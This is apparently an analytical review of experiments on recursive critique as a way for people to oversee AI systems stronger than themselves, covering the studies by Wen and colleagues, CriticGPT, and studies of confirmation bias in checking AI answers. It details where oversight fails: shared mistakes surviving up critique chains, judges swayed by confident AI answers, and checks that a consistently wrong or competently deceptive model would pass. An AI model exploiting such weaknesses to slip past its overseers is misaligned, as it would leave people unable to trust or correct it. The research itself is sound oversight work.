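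Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise than comparing them on different ones, because only the questions that exactly one method gets right affect the result. The C2s' largest lead is in mathematics, between two and three questions. At best, they got three questions right that the vote got wrong, and the reverse never happened. But if the two methods were equally good, three such questions would still all favor the same method a quarter of the time. Any question that only the vote got right would weaken the evidence further. So no single task can show that a C2 beats a vote among C1s.

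Across all five tasks, the leads total about five questions out of 320. If the C2 and the vote differed on 30 of those questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of five or six, about the square root of 30.

The C3s did better against their rivals. On CET-6 a C3 scored 67.19%, 3.91 points above the best lower vote, the one among five C1s. On mathematics it scored 93.75%, 2.60 points above the vote among three C2s. These leads amount to about two and a half questions on CET-6 and just under two on mathematics, so the same caution applies. Under the recursive hypothesis, the vote among three C2s should also have been the best lower vote on CET-6, but the vote among five C1s narrowly beat it (63.28% against 63.02%).

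The experiment gives good evidence that a person who reads earlier attempts and critiques does better than someone who starts from nothing. Across the five tasks, C2s were right on about 51 more questions out of 320 than single outputs were. They were also right on about 15 more than single C1s, and ahead of them on every task, so that difference is probably real too. The evidence that a C2 is a better use of labour than more C1s is weak.

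### Could the second critics tell who was right?

The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of how well C2 authors chose between critics. Suppose they accepted any answer that both C1s gave, and used their own judgment only when exactly one C1 was right. Tossing a coin in those cases would give the same accuracy as a single C1, so any gain must come from choosing better than chance.

Let *p* be the accuracy of a C1. If the two C1s err independently, exactly one is right on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the questions. On mathematics *p* is 0.825, so this happens on 29% of the questions. To raise accuracy by 8.1 points, C2 authors had to choose the right critic on about 78% of those. The same calculation gives 67% for Chinese reading, 63% for the visual puzzles, and 56% for both CET-6 and the civil-service questions.

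These estimates are imprecise because they rest on the same few questions. They are probably too low, because two C1 authors who read the same outputs will share some mistakes. Shared mistakes make disagreements rarer, so C2 authors must have chosen correctly in a larger share of them to produce the same gain. However, some of the gain may have come from C2 authors who rejected both critics and found the right answer themselves, which would bias the estimates upward.

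Still, the difference between mathematics and English makes sense. A third person can redo the disputed step in a calculation, but has less to go on when the dispute is about an English passage and all three people have weak English. On CET-6, the first critics were right 58% of the time, and second critics, who understood the passage no better, improved on that by only 3 points.

### Other reasons the scores could rise

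The experiment cannot show whether it was the outputs or the critiques that helped the C2 authors. Seeing other people's answers and reasons makes a multiple-choice question easier, because they draw attention to options the reader might have dismissed. This could raise the scores of C1 and C2 authors even if nobody judged any critique.

Equal-effort voting doesn't show whether C2 authors benefit from critiquing a critique or from reading several attempts, because a vote counts answers without anybody reading the reasons. A better comparison would be a person who reads four outputs and then answers the question, which also takes five pieces of work but involves no critique of a critique. If that person did as well as a C2 author, the benefit would come from reading several attempts. Another group could see the four earlier answers without any reasoning, to separate the value of the arguments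 from the value of knowing what others chose. Wen and colleagues ran neither comparison.

Practice is another possible cause. People can only criticise an answer after someone has written it, so for any given question the higher levels came later. The researchers held feedback sessions along the way and used them to improve the procedure and the guidelines. Random assignment balances differences between the people working at each level, but the difference in timing remains.

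The shorter times also save work only for the person at the top of the chain. On Chinese reading, a C2 took 10 minutes, compared with 18 for answering the question directly, but the five pieces of work behind that C2 took 74 minutes. On CET-6, a C3 took 14 minutes, and the work behind it took about 117. Saving time only at the top may be enough if AI systems write everything below, but when people write every level, a chain takes about as much time as the votes it is compared with.

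The exam questions also limit what we can learn about oversight from the results. Every question had a known answer, and people of ordinary ability could solve many of them alone. The wrong answers were honest mistakes, and nobody was trying to mislead the next reader.

### Is it easier to compare than to judge?

Wen and colleagues offer three explanations for their results. Higher-level critics can attend to general principles instead of details. Each level gives the next a structured context. And people are better at comparing two things than at judging one alone, and everyone above the bottom level compares a pair.

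The first explanation fits poorly with the researchers' guidelines, which told people writing C2s and C3s to check the critics' evidence and look for gaps in their reasoning, both of which involve working on details. The second is plausible, but testing it would require the missing comparison with four outputs.

The third explanation can account for only part of the gains. Pairs first appear at C1, where people compare two outputs, and people writing C2s and C3s also read pairs. Pairing might therefore explain why C1s beat outputs by 11 points on average, but not why C2s beat C1s by a further 5 points, unless critiques are easier to compare than outputs.

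The claim that people are better at comparing things than at scoring them comes from research on education. In *comparative judgment*, examiners look at many pairs of essays and choose the better one in each pair, instead of marking each essay. A statistical model then turns their choices into a score for every essay. Wen and colleagues cite two papers for the claim, but one of them disputes how well anyone has supported it.

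*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) found that advocates of the method seldom back the claim with anything beyond the work of two psychologists, Louis Thurstone and Donald Laming. In the 1920s, Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples and short statements. But a judge comparing essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard for what a good essay looks like. Laming did argue that people compare better than they judge in isolation, but he added that their comparisons are "little better than ordinal". He also thought that people without an objective basis for a judgment are easily swayed by others' suggestions.

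These doubts apply strongly to critique chains. On CET-6, a C2 author reads an English passage, two answers with reasons and two critiques, which is much more than anyone can hold in mind at once. The critiques are also other people's suggestions, which are most likely to sway a reader who can't check them.

The other paper, *The problem of assessing problem solving* (Jones and Inglis, 2015), is more favorable to comparative judgment. Experts assessed 750 secondary school students' work on a specially written mathematics exam, using both comparative judgment and a careful, expensive marking procedure. Comparative judgment did well on agreement between judges and on validity. This is good evidence that it can assess open-ended work, but it doesn't show that comparing pairs is what makes the judgments good.

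In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018), of the exam board Cambridge Assessment, tested that directly with 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. In earlier studies, 17 examiners had marked every essay, and a different group of 16 had compared random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. Scores from comparative judgment predicted the students' results in other English assessments better than one examiner's mark did.

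They then simulated the comparison study using the ordinary marks. For every pair of essays that a judge had compared, they looked up which essay one of the markers had scored higher and counted that as the marker's choice. The resulting scores predicted the other results about as well as scores from the real comparisons did. With the number of judgments and the analysis held equal, it made little or no difference whether examiners had looked at pairs. Equal-effort voting does something close to this for critiques, and it similarly suggests that much of the advantage came from having more judgments.

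Comparative judgment did offer speed. A comparison took 3.5 minutes and gave information about two essays, while marking one essay took roughly 7 minutes. According to Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload*, an earlier report for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had found that paired comparison could match the accuracy of double marking in significantly less time.

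That advantage may not carry over to critique chains. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) told judges not to re-mark the essays, and that a gut reaction was fine and needed no justification. But people who write C1s have to justify their choice in writing. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a C1 took 15 minutes on average, compared with 17 for an output.

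Benton and Gallacher also attributed much of the method's apparent advantage to its statistical model, which adjusts for differences between strict and lenient judges. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (2025) tests this by reanalysing published studies without the model. Raw scores were less reliable or less valid in about a fifth of cases, so the model sometimes matters but cannot explain the whole advantage. Verdicts in a critique chain are not adjusted by such a model.

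Repetition matters more for the comparison with critique chains. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons for each piece of work are generally enough for reliable results. A C2 is one person's reading of one pair, and we can infer little about how far to trust a single comparison from the reliability of scores based on ten or more.

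Judges can also agree reliably and be wrong. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), by researchers at Ofqual, notes that studies have shown comparative judgment to be highly reliable and replicable, but that few have checked its accuracy. The paper is concerned only with whether examiners who compare scripts from two versions of an exam can tell which version was harder. Accuracy is easier to measure in critique experiments, which can use exam questions with known answers.

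Jones and Inglis replied to the criticism in a 2023 article, *The validity of comparative judgement*. They agreed that nobody should assume the method is valid, and listed studies in which its scores matched other measures of the same skill. Some of those studies also bear on who can judge. Research mathematicians compared pairs of mathematical work, as did postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16. The postgraduates' judgments were unreliable, and their scores matched the mathematicians' only modestly. Students who judged their own classmates' work fell in between. Comparing work side by side did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

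## Experiments: people judging AI critiques

An AI critic might supply some of the subject knowledge that a human judge lacks, but the judge has to decide whether to believe the critic. Researchers first studied this with a single layer of critique, in which a model criticises a piece of work and a person reads both.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people a long passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to report every flaw they could find in the summary. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt, edit or ignore them. They edited only about 15% of the critiques they adopted.

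People who saw the model's critiques reported more flaws, but they might have been accepting whatever it suggested. To check, the researchers asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary and record what it was. People who saw critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. The writers also judged whether each reported flaw was real, and accepted 71% of those reported by people who saw critiques and 73% of those reported by people who didn't.

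The reports were therefore about as reliable as before, but people with help reported more valid flaws, 0.96 per summary, up from 0.62. At those acceptance rates, invalid complaints also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Even with help, people missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

The same study tested whether a model that can recognise a bad answer can also say what is wrong with it. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each answer had a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer and a person judged how serious the criticism was. On summaries, the yes-or-no judgments picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger.

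Bare judgments did not always beat critiques, which did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension quizzes. Bare judgments may also benefit from irrelevant clues, such as a writing style typical of careless labelers. But if a model can detect a bad summary without stating a fault that a person accepts, a second critic might likewise rate a critique (C1) as wrong and still fail to write a critique of it (C2) that persuades anyone.

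### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI researchers later tested critiques on work closer to what people use AI for. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

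Anyone judging a critique may be unable to check an obscure complaint or may not notice what the critique has left out. The planted bugs solved this problem because contractors had a description of each one. When contractors compared critiques without a description of a known bug, they agreed with one another less often. Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs, where contractors had no such description, performed much worse in automated tests. Low agreement doesn't prove that people chose badly, but it suggests that critiques are hard to judge without already knowing where the problem is. An overseer of a strong AI system would usually lack that knowledge.

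The trained critic did better than the contractors it was supposed to help. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

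But the critic also invented bugs, and critiques that caught more real bugs tended to contain more invented ones. To adjust this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program, scored each with the reward model, and added a bonus for every passage the critique flagged. A larger bonus favored longer critiques, which missed fewer real bugs but contained more invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing each setting would have required repeating the whole training process.

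A second critic could be used to reject false complaints, and in this study people did that job. Contractors started from the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's own and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. So people could recognise some bad criticism without having found the bugs themselves.

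The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had criticized. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. An overseer with limited time could still use the critic to decide which answers to look at again.

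The programs were short, and the researchers did not test bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to explain. They also did not determine when another layer of assistance would be worth adding.

A person and an AI system together are not necessarily more accurate than the AI system alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams lost most on decision tasks and gained on content creation tasks. When the AI system was better than the person, the team usually did worse than the AI system. Judging critiques is a decision task, and oversight of advanced AI concerns systems that are better than the overseer.

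### People at the end of an AI-written chain

The second experiment by Wen and colleagues put people in that position with more than one layer of critique. It used the same annotators as the experiment with human-written chains, but the questions were harder and AI wrote the chains. The mathematics questions were the last two multiple-choice questions on Gaokao papers, which are the hardest. The English questions were reading comprehension from TEM4, an exam for university students majoring in English. Most annotators could not reliably answer either kind.

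Two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-72B (about ten times larger), wrote the chains. In each setting, a model answered the question, criticised its own answers and criticised its own critiques, and then a person wrote the last step. For example, a person writing a C1 read two AI outputs, and a person writing a C3 read AI-written outputs, C1s and C2s.

The table gives people's accuracy at each level, the AI's accuracy when it wrote the same level itself, and the difference between them. It also compares people's accuracy with the AI's one level below, as Wen and colleagues do. The AI wrote no C3s. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

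| Setting | Level | People (%) | AI, same level (%) | People's lead over AI at the same level (points) | People's lead over AI one level below (points) | Confidence | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | Output | 43.75 | 46.09 | −2.3 | – | 2.19 | 23.2 |
| | C1 | 53.12 | 47.66 | +5.5 | +7.0 | 2.58 | 22.9 |
| | C2 | 56.25 | 50.78 | +5.5 | +8.6 | 3.16 | 23.9 |
| | C3 | 54.69 | – | – | +3.9 | 3.11 | 16.6 |
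| Mathematics, 72B | Output | 43.75 | 63.28 | −19.5 | – | 2.19 | 23.2 |
| | C1 | 68.75 | 61.72 | +7.0 | +5.5 | 3.38 | 25.4 |
| | C2 | 70.31 | 64.06 | +6.3 | +8.6 | 3.63 | 21.3 |
| | C3 | 65.62 | – | – | +1.6 | 3.47 | 22.9 |
| English, 7B | Output | 34.38 | 52.34 | −18.0 | – | 3.23 | 22.4 |
| | C1 | 59.38 | 61.72 | −2.3 | +7.0 | 3.75 | 17.6 |
| | C2 | 67.19 | 64.84 | +2.3 | +5.5 | 3.77 | 18.1 |
| | C3 | 64.06 | – | – | −0.8 | 3.80 | 16.5 |
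| English, 72B | Output | 34.38 | 65.62 | −31.2 | – | 3.23 | 22.4 |
| | C1 | 67.19 | 65.62 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 3.88 | 16.6 |
| | C2 | 64.06 | 67.97 | −3.9 | −1.6 | 3.86 | 15.5 |
| | C3 | 71.88 | – | – | +3.9 | 3.81 | 16.9 |

People did much better with AI outputs to read than on their own. In all four settings, their accuracy rose by 9 to 33 points from outputs to critiques of those outputs (C1s), then mostly levelled off. People writing critiques of C1s (C2s) were more accurate than people writing C1s in three settings and less accurate in the fourth. Critiques of C2s (C3s) were less accurate than C2s in three settings and more accurate in one.

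These later changes are small. The percentages match 64 questions per setting, so the three falls from C2 to C3 were one, three and two questions, and the one rise was five. Across the four settings, people were right on 159 of 256 questions when writing C1s, 165 when writing C2s and 164 when writing C3s. The experiment provides little evidence that a second layer of AI critique helps people, and none that a third does.

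Accuracy had kept rising at C3 when people wrote the whole chain. One plausible reason for the difference is that a single model wrote everything below the last step in this experiment, so each new layer could repeat the model's earlier mistakes.

### Which AI verdict should people have to beat?

Wen and colleagues conclude that recursive critique lets people oversee AI systems that outperform them, because people beat the AI's verdict from the level below in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average. This shows that a person can usually improve on the particular texts they read.

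An overseer could also ask the AI to write the C1, instead of asking a person to read two AI outputs and write it. People should therefore also be compared with the AI at the same level, where both have read the same material. In that comparison, people lead by about 3 points on average at both C1 and C2.

The results differed by subject. In mathematics, people beat the AI at the same level in all four comparisons, by 5 to 7 points. In English, they won two and lost two, and were slightly behind on average. Each lead in mathematics is three to five questions out of 64, so chance could explain any one of them. The two models' results are also not independent if they came from the same questions. But the pattern is plausible, since second critics also gained more in mathematics than in English when people wrote the whole chain.

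People gained most reliably on mathematics, but this was also the weakest test of oversight because the AI was hardly better than unaided people. The 7B model scored 46% against their 44%, a difference of one or two questions.

Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. People working alone answered only 34% of the English questions correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options, yet they rated their confidence at 3.23. In mathematics they were more accurate, at 44%, but much less confident, at 2.19. In the English settings, reading an AI-written chain raised confidence to about 3.8 at every level, regardless of how accuracy changed.

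The time savings also depended on the subject. Judging the English chains took people 15 to 18 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for answering alone. In mathematics, judging usually took about as long as solving the problem.

### The questions that were left out

Before the experiment, Wen and colleagues removed every question that the models always got right or always got wrong. They reasoned that a model's outputs on such questions are all alike and so unsuitable for testing critique. Identical answers do leave a critic little to compare, but the removal also excludes cases where models are consistently right or consistently wrong, and both matter for oversight.

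When the model always answers a question correctly, a person can only make the result worse, so removing these questions removes many chances to reject a correct answer. When the model always answers a question incorrectly, the chain probably contains no correct answer for anyone to defend, and the person has to notice the mistake without help. An overseer is most needed in these cases.

The model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the remaining questions. A reader will often see two different answers, which is a warning. The results therefore show how well people settle disagreements that the AI has already revealed.

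As an invented example, suppose a model always gets half of an exam's questions right, always gets 20% wrong, and is sometimes right on the other 30%. If people improve accuracy by 6 points on that 30%, they raise the overall score by 1.8 points. But if they also change 4% of the answers the model always gets right to wrong ones, they lower the score by 2 points, and accepting the model's answers would have been better.

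### Checking an AI that is usually right

Modulo Research, a British research company, has tested what happens when all of those cases are kept and the evaluator knows that the AI is usually right. It mainly worried about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A related tendency is *automation bias*, assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to contrary evidence. Someone who oversees a capable AI system will probably have seen its answer, and will have good reason to expect it to be right.

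Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the preliminary experiment in full in an extended version of *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each option.

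People were 55% accurate on their own and 71% accurate after talking to the model, whose direct answers were 75% accurate. People who had read arguments for both options scored 73%. Those who hadn't scored 69%, which was significantly worse than the model.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a correction rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which is the corruption rate. Because the model was right 75% of the time, people could beat it only if their correction rate was more than three times their corruption rate. It was only about twice as high.

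Even that correction rate overstates how well people did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions is sensible against a weak model, but it would fail against one that is wrong in a consistent way or deceives competently.

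When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't, and they moved less towards the model's answer overall. The accuracy result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating. However, the stated probabilities of people who had read both arguments were less accurate overall, probably because trusting the model more is a good policy when it is right 75% of the time.

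### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions on the same subjects over several weeks. The answers came from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and the researchers told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, without using other AI systems.

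Half of them also received a list of six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in a single word, and the first suggestion on the list was to look up both versions of that word. The list was a simple form of AI help, more like a set of places to look than a critique.

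The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73%, and people who didn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers alone would have scored 75%, with 36 right and 12 wrong. People corrected some of the wrong answers but changed about as many right answers to wrong ones.

Participants stated how likely each option was to be correct at three points: before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after twenty minutes of research. On average, their confidence in the AI's answer rose when they saw it and again after the research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, though the increases were smaller than when it was right.

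Their written explanations suggest how this happened. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as support. One, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But these searches would often have missed a flaw, so finding nothing was weak evidence that an answer was right. Experts who examined the lists for the 12 wrong answers judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among those GPT-4 had marked high priority, the figure was 55%.

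Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, but an unbiased person could also become more confident. Someone who knows that a source is right three times out of four, and finds partial support for its answer, can reasonably trust that answer somewhat more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who saw the AI's answer with a large group who did the same research without seeing it. The study's unassisted group had only ten people. Under either explanation, the checking failed to expose the errors, which is a bad outcome for an overseer.

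Paying for correct answers did not solve the problem. The first 67 participants received a fixed fee per question, and those with lists did slightly worse than those without. The other 39 received an extra $15 for each correct answer. In that wave the lists did no harm, but the two groups still scored only 75% and 74%.

The researchers stress that their results apply to simple forms of help, two-option questions, and people without expertise. Expert evaluators or a stronger protocol might do better. They also knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had worked better than just having people read a leading AI model's choice and its argument for it.

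### Knowing some answers and copying the rest

An earlier study, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, seemed more encouraging. It found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts from the study's test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

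The researchers suggest that people may have used their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't. This would make them more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating the model's arguments. The transcripts are inconclusive, because people may also talk longer about questions they find hard. Conversation length made no difference on the study's other task, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read in full.

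The same strategy could explain the results of Wen and colleagues. Suppose each annotator either knows an answer or guesses among four options. The unaided scores then imply that annotators knew 25% of the mathematics answers and 12.5% of the English ones. If they had relied on that knowledge and copied an AI output on the remaining questions, they would have scored about 60% on mathematics with the smaller model and 72% with the larger one. Their actual C1 scores were 53% and 69%. On English, they would have scored about 58% and 70%, and their actual C1 scores were 59% and 67%.

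This calculation overstates the gains from this strategy, because the questions that people know are probably easier for the AI too, and people don't always know when they are right. Still, the annotators' gains are no larger than the strategy might produce. If that is where they came from, they would shrink as models learned what their overseers know, and vanish once the overseers had nothing to add.

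### Reading only the top of the chain

These biases are a particular problem for someone who reads only the last critique in a chain. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and its critic endorses 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. An endorsement should then raise the reader's confidence from 75% to only 78%. A reader who wrongly assumes the critic endorses only 20% of wrong answers will become 93% sure. The endorsement may look the same at either rate, so the reader also needs to know how often the critic catches errors, which someone has to measure on work whose faults are already known.

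The experiments suggest showing readers a case against the AI's answer as well as the case for it, since this helped when the AI was wrong. Readers could also judge the dispute before learning which side the AI favors, though the favored answer is usually visible in a critique chain. An overseer should measure people's accuracy separately on questions where the AI is wrong, since a high overall score may come from copying an AI that is usually right.

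A judge can correctly decide that an AI's answer is wrong without understanding the mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of oversight mostly check whether judges reach the correct verdict, and seldom whether they identify the actual flaw. Their test material includes about 1,300 expert-annotated, AI-written arguments for and against proposed Python programs. One set contains only arguments that classify a program correctly but misidentify what is wrong with it. Wen and colleagues score their annotators only on final answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the annotators would have rejected such arguments.

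## Experiments: models judging models' critiques

A person who reads only the last critique in a chain relies on the models that wrote everything below it. If a model's critiques of critiques are no more accurate than its first answers, the extra layers help that person little. Wen and colleagues tested this without people by having one model answer each question, criticise its own answers and then criticise its own critiques. The results were much weaker than those with people. The first version of their paper reported these tests in its main text, and later versions moved them to an appendix.

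### One model at every level

For each question, a model wrote seven outputs, then five C1s about the first two outputs, then three C2s and finally one C3. These were enough texts for the same equal-effort votes as in the experiment with people. Wen and colleagues ran the procedure ten times per question and averaged the results.

The questions came from five public test sets. MATH has competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro has reasoning questions with up to ten options, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. TruthfulQA has questions that can lead people to repeat popular misconceptions. On most of the data, critiques at every level struggled to beat the first answers. Wen and colleagues concluded that current models may have limited ability to criticise themselves, probably because their training includes few critiques.

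They then tested Google's Gemma2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B on harder questions. They kept only the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, but less than 70% of the time. The last column of the table gives the best result from a vote at a lower level that takes as much computation as one C3.

| Model | Test set | Output (%) | C1 (%) | C2 (%) | C3 (%) | Best equal-effort vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
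| Gemma2 9B | MATH | 22.82 | 26.14 | 26.90 | 27.32 | 26.60 |
| | GPQA | 19.68 | 24.43 | 22.60 | 22.63 | 23.92 |
| | TruthfulQA | 24.74 | 39.98 | 34.67 | 37.26 | 39.37 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 25.43 | 32.95 | 32.24 | 31.79 | 32.81 |
| | BoolQ | 31.36 | 32.59 | 29.67 | 32.44 | 30.24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MATH | 31.69 | 34.56 | 35.19 | 35.89 | 34.92 |
| | GPQA | 22.09 | 23.84 | 23.30 | 24.26 | 23.46 |
| | TruthfulQA | 25.73 | 39.57 | 37.87 | 38.66 | 38.45 |
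| | MMLU-Pro | 34.71 | 35.50 | 35.78 | 36.83 | 35.67 |
| | BoolQ | 25.98 | 27.14 | 26.53 | 28.16 | 26.12 |

C1s beat single outputs in all ten rows, by about 6 points on average for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. Later steps in the chain did not help overall. C2s were less accurate than C1s in seven rows, and C3s were more accurate than C1s in only five. On average, Qwen's C3s were 0.6 points better than its C1s, and Gemma's were 0.9 points worse. By contrast, when people wrote the whole chain, C2s beat C1s on every task.

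Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 24.74% to 39.98% when the model compared two of its answers (C1), fell to 34.67% when it compared two of those comparisons (C2), and rose again to 37.26% at C3. Accuracy was highest at C1, so an overseer would have done better to stop there.

### Why shared mistakes survive

Wen and colleagues also sorted the results by whether the two texts under review were both right, both wrong, or one right and one wrong. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in each case.

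| The two texts under review | Gemma C1 (%) | Gemma C2 (%) | Gemma C3 (%) | Qwen C1 (%) | Qwen C2 (%) | Qwen C3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3 | 46.5 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Both wrong | 13.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

When both texts were wrong, the models rarely found the right answer. Gemma did so 13.6% of the time at C1, 4.8% at C2 and 2.7% at C3, and Qwen between 1% and 2% of the time at every level. Random guessing on a question with four options would be right 25% of the time.

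A mistake that both C1s make is therefore very likely to reach the top of the chain. At these rates, if the two C2s err independently, the C2s and a C3 together would correct about 3% of such mistakes with Qwen and 7% with Gemma.

The falling figures for Gemma could mean that the model deferred more and more to the lower-level texts, but they could also come from a change in the questions. Two C1s that are both wrong tend to concern a harder question than two outputs that are both wrong, so the same reader would reach the right answer less often. Likewise, two C1s that are both right tend to concern an easier question, which could explain why Gemma preserved more right answers at higher levels.

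The instructions may also have encouraged deference. The C1 template included an instruction to identify which person's answer was correct, which suggests that one of them must be. The C3 template included a sample judgment accepting an answer because both reviewers and both judges had agreed on it. The human annotators, by contrast, could reject both texts. Better instructions might raise the rescue rate, but Wen and colleagues did not test any.

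When one text was right and the other wrong, the models did little better than chance. These cases matter most for the claim that a C2 is easier than a C1. A C2 takes as much work as a third C1. When the first two C1s agree, a majority vote follows them, and Qwen's C2s almost always do too. When they disagree, either the C2 or the third C1 breaks the tie. A C2 is therefore more useful than another C1 mainly if reading the dispute makes its author better at breaking ties than someone who has read only the outputs. Qwen's C2s broke ties correctly 55.7% of the time and Gemma's 46.5%. People judging human-written critiques of mathematics chose the right critic in an estimated 78% of disputes.

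TruthfulQA must be an exception to these rates. With Qwen's rates at C1, comparing two independent outputs could raise accuracy by at most about 3 points, whatever the mix of questions, but accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 14 points. The model must have recognised the right answer much more often on that test set. Perhaps a truthful answer to a question about a misconception is hard to think of but easy to accept once it is written down.

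### The effect of choosing hard questions

Keeping only the questions that a model usually gets wrong makes critique look better than it is. The lower the starting accuracy, the higher the corruption rate can be before critique stops raising accuracy. When outputs are right 25% of the time, critique raises accuracy as long as the corruption rate is less than three times the correction rate.

Gemma's rates give a rough idea of how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, and suppose two outputs err independently. The chance that a C1 is right is then

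0.643*p*² + 0.423 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.136(1 − *p*)².

This is greater than *p* only when *p* is below about 30%. If outputs are right half the time, C1s are right 41% of the time. On the questions the filter selected, Gemma's outputs were right between 20% and 31% of the time, depending on the test set, so critique was almost certain to help. Gemma would presumably change fewer right answers to wrong ones on easier questions, so the formula overstates the harm there. With Qwen's rates, C1s help slightly when outputs are right less than about 87% of the time.

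The filter also makes voting less accurate. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 25% of the time, a majority vote among seven of its answers will be right only about 7% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. In nearly every row of the results, the vote among seven outputs did worse than a single output. C3s beat the best equal-effort vote in seven of the ten rows, usually by about a point, but the filter had weakened those votes.

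There may also be a smaller bias. If Wen and colleagues selected questions using the same outputs they later scored, some questions passed the filter because the model did worse than usual on them by chance, and part of any later improvement on those questions would be a return to its usual performance. With 70 outputs per question, this effect should be small.

Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a leading model would judge its own critiques today. The problem with the choice of questions would remain with any model.

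### When the critic is weaker than the author

In May 2025, Wen and colleagues added a test closer to how an overseer would use the method. A *supervised model* answered mathematics problems and criticised its own work up to some level, then a separate *critic model* wrote the last critique. In a *weak-to-strong* setting, the critic is the weaker model, as a person would be when overseeing a very capable AI system.

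The researchers used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and assumed that larger ones were more capable. Because the publicly released versions might have been trained differently, the researchers started from the base models and trained each on the same 282,000 examples. They then used the critics' final verdicts as preference data to train a reward model. They built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B so that it would not resemble the models under test.

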